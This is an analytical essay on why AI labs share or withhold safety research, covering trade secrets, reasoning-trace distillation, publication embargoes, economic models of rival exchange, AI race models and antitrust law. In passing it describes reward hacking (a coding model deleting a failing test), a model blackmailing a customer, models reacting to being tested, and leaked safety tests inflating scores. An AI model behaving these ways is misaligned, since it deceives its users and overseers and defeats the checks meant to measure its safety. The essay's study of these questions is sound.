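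The ruling is good news for companies that hire from rivals, but it should reassure research partners much less. xAI's first amended complaint failed largely because it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had acquired or used any of the secrets. In a joint project with an NDA, Lab B would have acknowledged in writing that it received Lab A's secrets. Lab A would still struggle to prove that Lab B misused them, and Lab B would still struggle to disprove it, so both have reason to be nervous.

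Apple v. OpenAI is about consumer hardware, but it shows how quickly trade secret disputes can spread. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. OpenAI filed counterclaims on November 27, alleging that a man who worked at OpenAI for six months took documents about a new device and then returned to Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Each company denies the other's allegations. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have relatively few other ways to protect their technology.

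### What different safety results give away

AI companies keep much more than their code secret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the industry was withholding key information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of AI developers quoted by Writing Partners, found the whole industry opaque about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. A safety result can unintentionally reveal some of this information.

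Training methods probably reveal the most. If Lab A finds a way to make its models more honest, Lab B can't reproduce it without knowing what data Lab A used, how it scored the model's answers, and when in training it did so. These details also affect how good the product is. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on accounts from current and former lab employees, gives the example of methods that reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Customers won't pay for a coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and that behavior is also a safety concern.

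Oversight methods reveal what a lab worries about and what it can detect. If a lab publishes a monitor designed for AI agents that manage training runs, a rival can infer that the lab has such agents. Some oversight methods are also useful for training. If a system can reliably judge whether difficult work is correct, a company can use it to grade millions of practice answers and train a more capable model on the results.

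Interpretability findings describe a particular model's internals, so they may reveal its size and structure. They can also suggest improvements. For example, if researchers discover that a tenth of a network contributes almost nothing, the company can try removing it to make the model cheaper to run. A lab can avoid revealing this information by publishing results from a small or old model, but readers then have to guess whether they apply to the current one.

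Reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces before its answer, reveal so much about how the model solves problems that companies have reason to hide them from their own customers.

Test sets contain little about how a lab trains its models. Their problem is that they stop working when they spread. Suppose a model would behave safely in 60% of a test's scenarios, but during training it came across 30% of the scenarios along with the right responses. If it gets all of those right and behaves as usual in the rest, it will score

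0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%.

Developers can train a model on leaked safety tests without meaning to cheat, because they train models on text from the internet, where leaked tests end up. A lab that shares its private tests therefore risks losing its ability to measure whether its models are safe.

Incident reports can identify customers, describe security weaknesses and show how long a company took to notice a problem. They also reveal where the company has deployed its models. Self-driving car companies have been reluctant to share crash data for similar reasons.

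Even a failure rate, which looks more harmless because it is a single number, can reveal how much a company's product is used. If a company reports 12 serious failures at a rate of 0.4 per million conversations, anyone can work out that it had 30 million conversations, which it may not have wanted to publish. The rate itself is also useful to a competitor's sales staff.

Reports that something went wrong are mostly embarrassing, while explanations of how to fix it tend to contain know-how. An NDA is better at preventing embarrassment than at protecting know-how, because if Lab B leaks Lab A's failure rate to a journalist, Lab A will learn of the leak, but if Lab B secretly uses Lab A's training method, Lab A may never know. Labs should therefore find it easier to exchange warnings than remedies, although remedies are what would make their models safer.

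### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A company can't always tell in advance whether a safety result will be commercially valuable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed together and published in 2017. They were trying to solve a safety problem. Programmers often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may cause harm.

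Their solution was to let people compare pairs of behaviours and to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one they would prefer. In the usual version, the reward model gives each behaviour a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the comparisons people made. They then train the main system to produce behaviour that scores highly. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

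The method worked very well on language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. *On closed-door AI safety research* credits the method with making chatbots possible, which made the labs profitable and led to more capabilities research.

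People disagree about whether publishing it was a mistake. Other researchers might have found something similar within a year or two, and the method did make models less likely to produce abusive or dangerous answers. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, discussed how hard its overall impact is to assess in a 2023 review. But a lawyer reviewing the 2017 paper, with its simulated robot doing backflips, would have had no reason to think it would help create an industry, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they share today.

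### Reasoning traces and distillation

Outside researchers want to see reasoning traces because the final answer often doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be responding to the danger or to signs that it is being tested, and a trace can sometimes show which. With only the answer, a researcher has to guess from the model's behaviour over many trials.

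Rivals can use the same text for distillation. If they train their own model on the answers alone, it learns, for example, that the solution to an equation is 17. If they also train it on the traces, it learns which method to try, how to check the result and when to start again.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work, using its own models. It trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its reasoning model, R1. The trained model solved 73% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples.

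When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text and cited competitive advantage as one reason. In May 2025 Google switched to summaries for its Gemini models, and Anthropic began summarising the longer reasoning traces of its new Claude models. DeepSeek left R1's traces visible. Users can learn roughly what a model did from a summary, but another model usually writes it, so a safety researcher can't tell whether a step missing from the summary was also missing from the reasoning.

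The law may not protect companies that leave their traces visible. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, studying or testing a publicly available product is a lawful way to learn its secrets in the EU. AI companies forbid distillation in their terms of service, but Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* calls it an open question whether breaking those terms turns lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation. In the closest precedent it discusses, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from an insurance website in four days. A US appeals court held that the public availability of each quote was not a sufficient defense.

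Distillation is also one of the few subjects where the labs share a commercial interest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. So the labs can exchange sensitive information when it helps protect their products, but it is less clear that they would when it might help one of them catch up with another.

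For the monitoring study, Lab B would have to show Lab A raw traces. About 1,800 harmless transcripts would be enough to set the monitor's cut-off, less than a four-hundredth of what DeepSeek used. Even a set that small could help Lab A train its own model. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers made an existing model much better at competition mathematics with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, whose traces came from a Google model. Lab A would probably gain less, because it already has a strong reasoning model. Lab B could reduce the risk further by choosing tasks with little commercial value, but the study would then be weaker evidence of how the monitor performs in real use.

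### What the labs publish

The best-documented change in publication policy is Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", the 2017 work that introduced the design behind most of today's language models.

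An embargo of this kind can affect safety research even if it doesn't mention safety, because much safety research is about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's models and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. It might have withheld the work on OpenAI's models because it feared retaliation. The same year, however, DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI.

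Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how much of its safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collects these statements, also cites a former policy researcher who found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

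French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen was mostly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and much of that work involves building systems rather than writing papers. Gao was describing a smaller field in which papers are the usual product. Adler's account is harder to reconcile with Gao's, but Gao acknowledged that others at the company might feel more pressure than he did.

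The complaints about OpenAI extend beyond safety. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, left in October 2024 and said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a later dispute over economic research, in which insiders suggested the company had grown wary of publishing findings about job losses.

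Two Anthropic employees describe a more permissive policy. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a prominent employee said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. A lead researcher there later said that people were "generally very free to publish things", though teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Both were describing their own employer, and neither gave figures.

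Reports from 2026 suggest that AI companies are becoming less open, but they say little about safety research in particular. In June, The Information described a campaign by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, to get academics to publish more open research in response to cutbacks by frontier AI companies. The blog Roughly Daily quotes a *Science* article whose headline said AI's top startups were "barely publishing their research".

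### Are labs hoarding safety research?

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research unpublished for commercial reasons. It suggests several motives. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one, particularly among corporate customers. It might expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply with them. Or it might have found a safety technique that costs too much to use, and want to avoid questions about why it isn't using the technique.

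These motives are plausible, but some of them also give a lab a reason to publish. A company can't earn much of a reputation for safety from work nobody has heard of. A lab that is ahead on some technique might want regulators to require it, which they can't do if they don't know it exists. Customers have much more reason to pay for a model that doesn't delete their files than for one that slightly lowers the risk of a global catastrophe. The incentive to keep research secret should therefore be strongest for work that makes products more reliable, and weakest for work on dangers that no single customer would pay to prevent.

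Safety research also goes unpublished for more mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, which a safety team may prefer to spend on the next model. Much of the work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper, even if together they matter a lot. According to the essay itself, these reasons probably account for most unpublished safety research.

Some results are dangerous to publish. A working method for getting past a released model's safeguards would help criminals before the company could fix the weakness. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour will learn to misbehave, but keeping those papers secret would also keep them from people trying to prevent such behaviour. A company can cite these dangers sincerely or as an excuse for secrecy, and outsiders will usually struggle to tell which.

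Fear of bad press is harder to classify. The essay treats it as a motive for hoarding because bad press costs money, but a lab that only wants to avoid headlines could still share its findings with rivals in private. A lab that wants to keep an advantage would withhold them from rivals as well as the public. A confidential channel between labs would therefore help only with the fear of bad press.

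The evidence about why labs keep some safety research internal is weak. It comes mainly from a few current and former employees, some anonymous, talking about different years and different kinds of work. People who left unhappily may be more willing to talk, while current staff have reasons to be careful, perhaps more so since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that labs keep some of this research internal, but much less confidence about why.

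Simply knowing that a result is unpublished tells an outsider very little. Suppose a lab that hoards leaves 80% of its safety results unpublished, while a lab that is merely busy leaves 70% unpublished. Someone who considers the two equally likely, and then learns that a lab left a particular result unpublished, should raise the probability of hoarding from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%.

Decisions about finished papers are more informative, because a lack of time to write can't explain why a lab blocked one. DeepMind's embargo is the best evidence of this kind because it applies specifically to papers considered strategic. It shows that commercial considerations delay some research on generative AI, but not how much of that research would have made other companies' models safer.

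## When telling a rival pays and when it does not

Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, asked researchers about a principle calling for cooperation, trust and transparency among AI developers, and all of them agreed with it. But one of them, Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University, thought it might work better in universities than in companies, which have to think about competitive advantage.

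A company's side of the matter fits in one inequality. Sharing a finding pays a lab if

*G* + *R* > *L* + *K*.

*G* is what the lab gains when its rivals become safer, and *R* is the value of what it gets in return, such as a rival's findings. *L* is the expected competitive loss, which is the chance that a rival uses the finding to take business from the lab, multiplied by the value of that business. *K* is the coordination cost.

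### One lab's sum and society's

Suppose, with made-up figures, that sharing Lab A's monitor would cut the chance of a serious accident at Lab B by a tenth of a percentage point. Such an accident would cost Lab A $1 billion through stricter regulation and customers who lose faith in AI, so *G* is $1 million. In return, Lab B offers test results that Lab A values at $4 million. There is a 20% chance that the monitor helps Lab B take $30 million of profit from Lab A, so *L* is $6 million, and *K* is $2 million. Lab A would gain $5 million and lose $8 million, so it declines to share the monitor.

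Sharing the monitor is worth far more to society than to Lab A. If the accident would cost everyone, including Lab A, a total of $30 billion, sharing brings $30 million of safety, and Lab A receives only a thirtieth of that. Most of the $6 million that Lab A stands to lose goes to Lab B as profit or to customers as lower prices and better models. If we leave out *L* for that reason, and also leave out *R* in case some of it comes at Lab B's expense, the only remaining cost is $2 million of coordination for each lab. Lab A therefore turns down a project worth $26 million to society, and it doesn't have to be foolish or malicious to do so.

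(This sum ignores one real cost. If labs can't profit from what they learn, they have less reason to pay for learning it.)

Removing each barrier in turn shows which one stops a project. The table does this for four things Lab A might share, again with illustrative figures in millions of dollars.

| What Lab A might share | *G* + *R* | *L* | *K* | Net gain to Lab A | Net gain if *K* were zero | Net gain if *L* were zero |
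|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 5 | 6 | 2 | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| A warning about a new way around safeguards | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Its private safety tests | 5 | 4 | 3 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| An unpublished training method | 5 | 6 | 7 | −8 | −1 | −2 |

The appropriation concern stops the monitor project. Even with excellent project management, Lab A would refuse, because *L* alone is bigger than everything it would gain. The warning contains hardly anything to steal, but the burden of the paperwork exceeds the value of the exchange. Lowering either barrier far enough would rescue the private tests, while the training method needs both to be lowered. In general, cutting *K* can rescue a project only if *L* is smaller than *G* + *R*, and cutting *L* can rescue it only if *K* is smaller than *G* + *R*.

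### Why Lab A can't just sell the monitor

Lab A would share more if it could charge a good price, since the payment would count towards *R*. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why a good price is hard to get. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Suppose Lab A has discovered that a popular method for training honest models stops working on very large ones. Lab B might pay a lot to know this. But Lab B will want to know what it is buying, and as soon as Lab A describes the finding, Lab B has it. The monitor is slightly easier to sell, because Lab A can demonstrate it without handing over the code. Lab B still can't tell whether the monitor works on its own models until somebody runs it on them.

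The paradox would go away if the seller could keep full property rights in the information after showing it. Arrow thought no amount of legal protection could achieve that. It is hard to separate one item of information from similar ones, using information reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A buyer can also reproduce the information cheaply, which destroys the seller's monopoly.

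A buyer who can't inspect information before buying it may offer only what such information has been worth on average, which drives away the sellers with the best information. If half the monitors on offer would be worth $4 million to Lab B and the other half nothing, Lab B shouldn't pay more than $2 million for one it can't examine. A lab that has a good monitor but would incur $3 million in costs and expected losses by selling it will keep it, so the average quality of the monitors on offer falls.

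Arrow also pointed out that society can benefit when knowledge is hard to keep private. Once someone has produced knowledge, letting another person use it costs society almost nothing, so the efficient price is close to zero. But at a price of zero, companies have no reason to do the research, so Arrow expected private firms to do too little of it.

### Conversations between competitors

Labs can avoid setting a price by swapping findings, but each side then risks sharing a finding and getting nothing back. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of when rivals will talk honestly despite this risk.

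Two firms, A and B, take turns. A starts with an idea and can tell B, keep quiet or pass on a useless version. If B hears the real idea, it has a probability *p* of thinking of the next one, which builds on it; otherwise it has no chance. B then faces the same choice, and the conversation goes on until one of them has nothing to add.

Each idea lowers the cost of making a product and is worth *d* times as much as the one before, where *d* is less than 1. The firms share a fraction *θ* of their customers. A firm profits from every idea it knows when it sells to customers it doesn't share. For shared customers, competition pushes the price down to the less efficient firm's costs, so a firm profits only from ideas its rival lacks.

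Now suppose A has just had an idea worth *v*. By keeping quiet, A gains an edge over B with their shared customers, worth *θv*, but it ends the conversation. By speaking, A gives up that edge and can look forward to more ideas. The next one arrives with probability *p* and is worth *dv*, the one after that arrives with probability *p*² and is worth *d*²*v*, and so on. Together they are worth *v* × *pd*/(1 − *pd*) on average. Both firms will know these later ideas, so A profits from them only with the customers it doesn't share, a fraction 1 − *θ*. Speaking therefore pays if

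(1 − *θ*) × *pd*/(1 − *pd*) ≥ *θ*,

which simplifies to *pd* ≥ *θ*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.95, the firms will talk honestly as long as they share no more than 47.5% of their customers. Frontier labs sell similar services to many of the same companies, so their overlap may be much higher. At an overlap of 80%, each lab would have to expect a useful reply at least 84% of the time to talk honestly.

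The condition for honest exchange doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. Later ideas are worth less, but the gain from withholding one shrinks as fast as the gain from continuing to talk. Honest exchange therefore continues until one firm fails to come up with a new idea or circumstances change, for instance when a new product brings the two firms into the same market or one of them no longer expects much from the other.

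All this depends on the assumption that B can't have the next idea without hearing the last one. Stein shows that honest exchange can't survive without this assumption, because B would keep having ideas whatever A told it and wouldn't find out that A had lied until the conversation was over.

Two labs that swap finished results are in roughly this position. Labs working through the monitor's puzzling cases are better placed, because each needs the other's latest result before it can take the next step. This back-and-forth slows the project, but it also gives both labs a reason to be honest. AI agents may weaken that reason, since a lab whose own models can work out the next step has less need of its rival.

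Stein then adds more firms. Suppose A and B both know *k* ideas after talking, and B considers starting a conversation with C. To get one new idea from C, B has to hand over all *k*. With the same *p* and *d* and a customer overlap of 10%, B will talk to C only if *k* is six or less. Poor ideas can therefore travel a long way, while the best ones tend to stay with the people who developed them. This is bad for safety, because a method that works might stay with two labs while a half-formed worry reaches all of them.

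### What rival steel mills told each other

Competitors do trade knowledge in practice. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied American minimills, which melt scrap steel and roll it into products such as wire rod. The sample included the four firms with the largest capacity, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which competitors had described as unusual. Managers at every firm except Quanex said they routinely traded know-how with other firms, and some traded with direct competitors.

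The trading was informal. An engineer with a problem would call a counterpart at another company, perhaps someone he had met at a conference, and would then owe that person a favour. Some firms went further and trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Most of the firms' know-how was small refinements to equipment and technique, such as a flatter furnace roof that was expected to make loading faster. Two firms with large development programmes, Nucor and Chaparral, tried to keep some control over their innovations.

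Engineers refused requests for information that was vital to their own company. One firm, which was generally open, had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make. It kept the technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to produce. Its sales department was furious when the production staff then explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting.

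Firms also chose their partners carefully. Bayou Steel told von Hippel that how much firms exchanged depended on "what the other guy knows". Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the other minimills, though some of them disagreed. It considered makers of specialty steel its real competitors, and said secrecy was normal among them.

Von Hippel explains the pattern with a comparison. Suppose *v* is the value of a piece of know-how to a firm when its trading partner has it too, and *e* is the extra value of keeping it from the partner. If two firms start with one piece each, each firm gets *v* + *e* if both keep their know-how secret, and 2*v* if they swap. Swapping is better if *v* is greater than *e*. This is the inequality from the start of the section, with *R* equal to *v*, *L* equal to *e*, and both *G* and *K* close to zero. *K* was small because the engineers made these decisions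 themselves, without needing a lawyer's approval. Each firm could do even better by taking its partner's know-how and giving nothing, but it would then lose the benefit of future trades.

The value of exclusivity can change quickly. Aerospace engineers said they normally exchanged most know-how freely, stopped before a competition for an important government contract, and resumed after the award. A competent rival could reinvent most of this know-how, but not before the bid was due. Frontier labs release major models so often that they may spend most of the year in the equivalent of a bidding period.

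The minimill evidence comes from interviews, mostly by telephone, and von Hippel couldn't check what people said about their trading. Still, managers at separate firms gave detailed and very similar accounts. Applying the result to AI is harder. The steel engineers traded know-how that was useful but not vital, and nobody seems to have worried much about being sued. An AI researcher who called a friend at a rival lab about a training problem might expose both companies to a dispute like the one xAI started with OpenAI.

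### Agreeing on research in advance

Rivals can also plan research together instead of swapping results. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) worked out when joint planning increases research and when it reduces it.

In their model, two firms make the same product, and its price falls in a straight line as they sell more. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. An amount of research *x* lowers the firm's own cost per unit by *x* and its rival's by *βx*, where *β*, between 0 and 1, measures the spillover, the knowledge that reaches the rival without payment. Research has diminishing returns, so doubling *x* quadruples its cost. Firms that cooperate choose the research levels that maximise their combined profit but still compete for customers.

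Cooperation raises both research and output if *β* is above 0.5, and lowers both if it is below. One firm's research cuts its rival's costs through the spillover but also makes the firm a tougher competitor, and the net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2*β* − 1. If *β* is above 0.5, the rival gains, and a firm acting alone does too little research because it ignores that gain. Firms that care about their combined profit do less research when *β* is below 0.5, because each firm's research then hurts the other.

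A firm acting alone does research in proportion to (2 − *β*)/(*c* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)), and a cooperating firm does research in proportion to (1 + *β*)/(*c* − (1 + *β*)²). Here *c* depends on the cost of research and on how fast the price falls. When *c* is 9, cooperation increases research by 78% if *β* is 0.8 and reduces it by 40% if *β* is 0.2.

For AI safety, this favours joint work on findings that other labs could use as soon as they read them, such as a general result in interpretability. The case is weaker for techniques that are hard to copy and help sell a product. If two labs were each spending heavily to have the more reliable coding agent, an agreement to cooperate might lead both to spend less. In a 1990 erratum to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin add that spillovers tend to be larger in precompetitive research, which is far enough from products that rivals can share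 it without changing who wins customers. Spillovers also depend on how firms organise their cooperation, and integrated laboratories could raise *β* to 1.

The model leaves out coordination costs. It also leaves out accidents, so *G* is zero. The cut-off of one half comes from a simple example with two firms, and there is no reason to expect it to hold exactly for AI labs.

### Is safety knowledge different?

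Steel recipes and cheaper production methods are ordinary commercial knowledge. Perhaps labs should share safety work more readily than that kind of knowledge, because an accident at one lab harms them all, just as an accident at one nuclear company harms the whole industry.

A customer whose problem a model can't solve can try a rival's model and see whether it does better. But if a model blackmails a customer, the rival has trouble showing that its own model wouldn't, because serious failures are rare and proving that something is rare takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a lab needs about three million conversations without a failure. A frightened customer may therefore give up on AI instead of switching to a competitor, which would make *G* large and *L* small. Von Hippel gives a similar example from the chemical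 industry, where rivals had reason to tell each other about the hazards of dioxin.

This seems right for rare and serious failures that the public would blame on AI in general. But customers can compare a lot of safety-related behaviour in minutes, such as whether a model refuses harmless requests. A lab that can fix such refusals has the usual commercial reason to keep its method secret.

Even a warning about a serious danger can work as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

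A shared reputation also gives labs a reason to wait for somebody else to do the safety work. Suppose a better safety test would cost $3 million to develop and be worth $1 million to each of five labs. Together they would gain $5 million, but none would build it alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research probably has this problem, because its upfront costs are high and much of its benefit goes to other firms. Once the test exists, sharing it may cost very little. So a shared reputation gives some reason to expect labs to share finished safety work, but not much reason to expect them to do enough of it.

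Sharing is also harder when one lab is ahead, because the leader has more to lose by helping a rival and less to learn from it, much as Quanex believed about the other minimills. In Stein's model, this means a low chance of a useful reply. Yet the leader may have the most to fear from the labs behind it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. If companies behave the same way, the lab that most needs the leader's safety methods may have the least to offer in return.

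A lab with no findings to trade could offer to hold back some of its own research. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a laggard just behind the leader would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

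### Disclosure in models of AI races

The inequality takes the competitive loss as given, but a disclosure can also change how fast all the rivals work. In *Racing to the precipice*, an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger is greater when the teams know more about each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn that they are close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds that races between states for a dangerous military technology are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

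Secrecy about progress has dangers too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace when each sees its rival's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the arrangement build a bigger lead before the other can respond, which makes breaking it more attractive. So knowing about a rival's progress may help prevent a race between labs that have such an arrangement, even though it may set one off between labs that don't.

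In Ding's model, a lab finds proof that its AI system can do something dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning so that outsiders can protect themselves. The warning contains no technical secrets. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced systems, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced lab most, because it has the most valuable lead to lose. Advanced labs therefore withhold warnings more often, and because the rival knows this, it infers less from a published warning.

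In one version of Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Bigger rewards for reporting lead to more warnings but also to more racing. If the reward is large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings make an accident more likely overall.

Warnings reduce accident risk much more if labs can also send them through a confidential channel that the rival can't see, even one that reaches fewer defenders. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, because if it reacted more often, the advanced labs would all use the confidential channel and a public warning would no longer signal progress. About 31% of advanced labs and 33% of the others report what they have found, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as it is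 without the confidential channel.

Ding also proves that the warnings a lab chooses to give reduce the risk of an accident on average if its only gain from warning, *G*, is preventing an accident that would hurt it too. This is true even though some warnings provoke the rival, because the lab has already weighed the extra danger from a faster rival against the protection. The result no longer holds if the lab also gets publicity or a subsidy for speaking up. If Anthropic's warning was partly marketing, as its competitor suggested, its choice to warn is weaker evidence that the warning made anyone safer.

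A different worry is that labs may feel able to go faster once they share better safety techniques. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this effect in a model of three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when the labs race. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

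By this estimate the worry is justified, but it isn't a good reason to keep safety methods secret, since about two thirds or more of the benefit survives. The figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. They apply only to methods that improve safety alone. Sharing a dual-use finding, one that also makes models more capable, could have worse results. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that isn't very capable will hold off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Help that lets it catch up could remove that restraint.

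In Gan's analysis of capability research, a month's delay is a loss to each lab but reduces the danger. Racing labs accept another month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk, by 8.3 percentage points, while labs under a common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 points. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. The other 0.5 arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates.

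If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance every lab's models. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. The dangerous period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts would last 69 months instead of 18.

Actual publication is slower and less complete than this, and foreign rivals could read it too. The result also holds only if every lab takes part. If only one lab published its capability research, it would give up its lead and get nothing back, so its *L* would be enormous and its *R* would be zero.

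## Competition law as a cost of talking to rivals

In Gan's model, labs under a common rule develop AI more slowly than labs that race. If the labs wrote such a rule themselves, they might break US competition (antitrust) law. The same law applies to ordinary exchanges between competitors, such as the monitoring study. Joint research carries much less legal risk than an agreement about pace, but in the public debate of autumn 2026, people often conflated the two.

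### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se. A plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing it did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

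The Supreme Court described the steps of the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market. If it does, the companies must show a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A lawsuit against Lab A and Lab B over the monitoring study would probably fail at the first step, since the labs would still sell separate models and set their own prices. If the case went further, the labs could argue that better monitoring gives customers a more reliable product. Their legal risk would be greater if their researchers had also told each other the labs' launch dates, because that information wasn't necessary for the study.

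Safety alone is not a defence to an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Labs can therefore argue that joint research improves their products, but they may not succeed by arguing that the public is safer if better products arrive later.

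Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that slows down on its own doesn't violate it. Felstead uses a promise in OpenAI's charter to show how little can separate acting alone from making an agreement. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but the rival would presumably have to agree to be helped, and a court might then see the arrangement as two competitors agreeing to restrict output.

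### Which joint work is risky?

The easiest kind of joint work to defend under competition law is usually the exchange of research results, including test results, monitoring methods and explanations of why a model failed. Courts still have some reason to examine joint research. Rivals that plan research together may do less of it, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and customers may then lose improvements that competition would have produced.

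Sharing release plans is riskier. Suppose two labs each plan to launch a model in March for fear that the other will launch first. If they learn that neither will be ready before September, both can take their time, and customers wait six months longer even though no one proposed a delay. A plaintiff could cite the exchange as evidence of an unspoken agreement.

Testing a rival's unreleased models is awkward for the same reason. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Fear of giving away trade secrets would explain it just as well.

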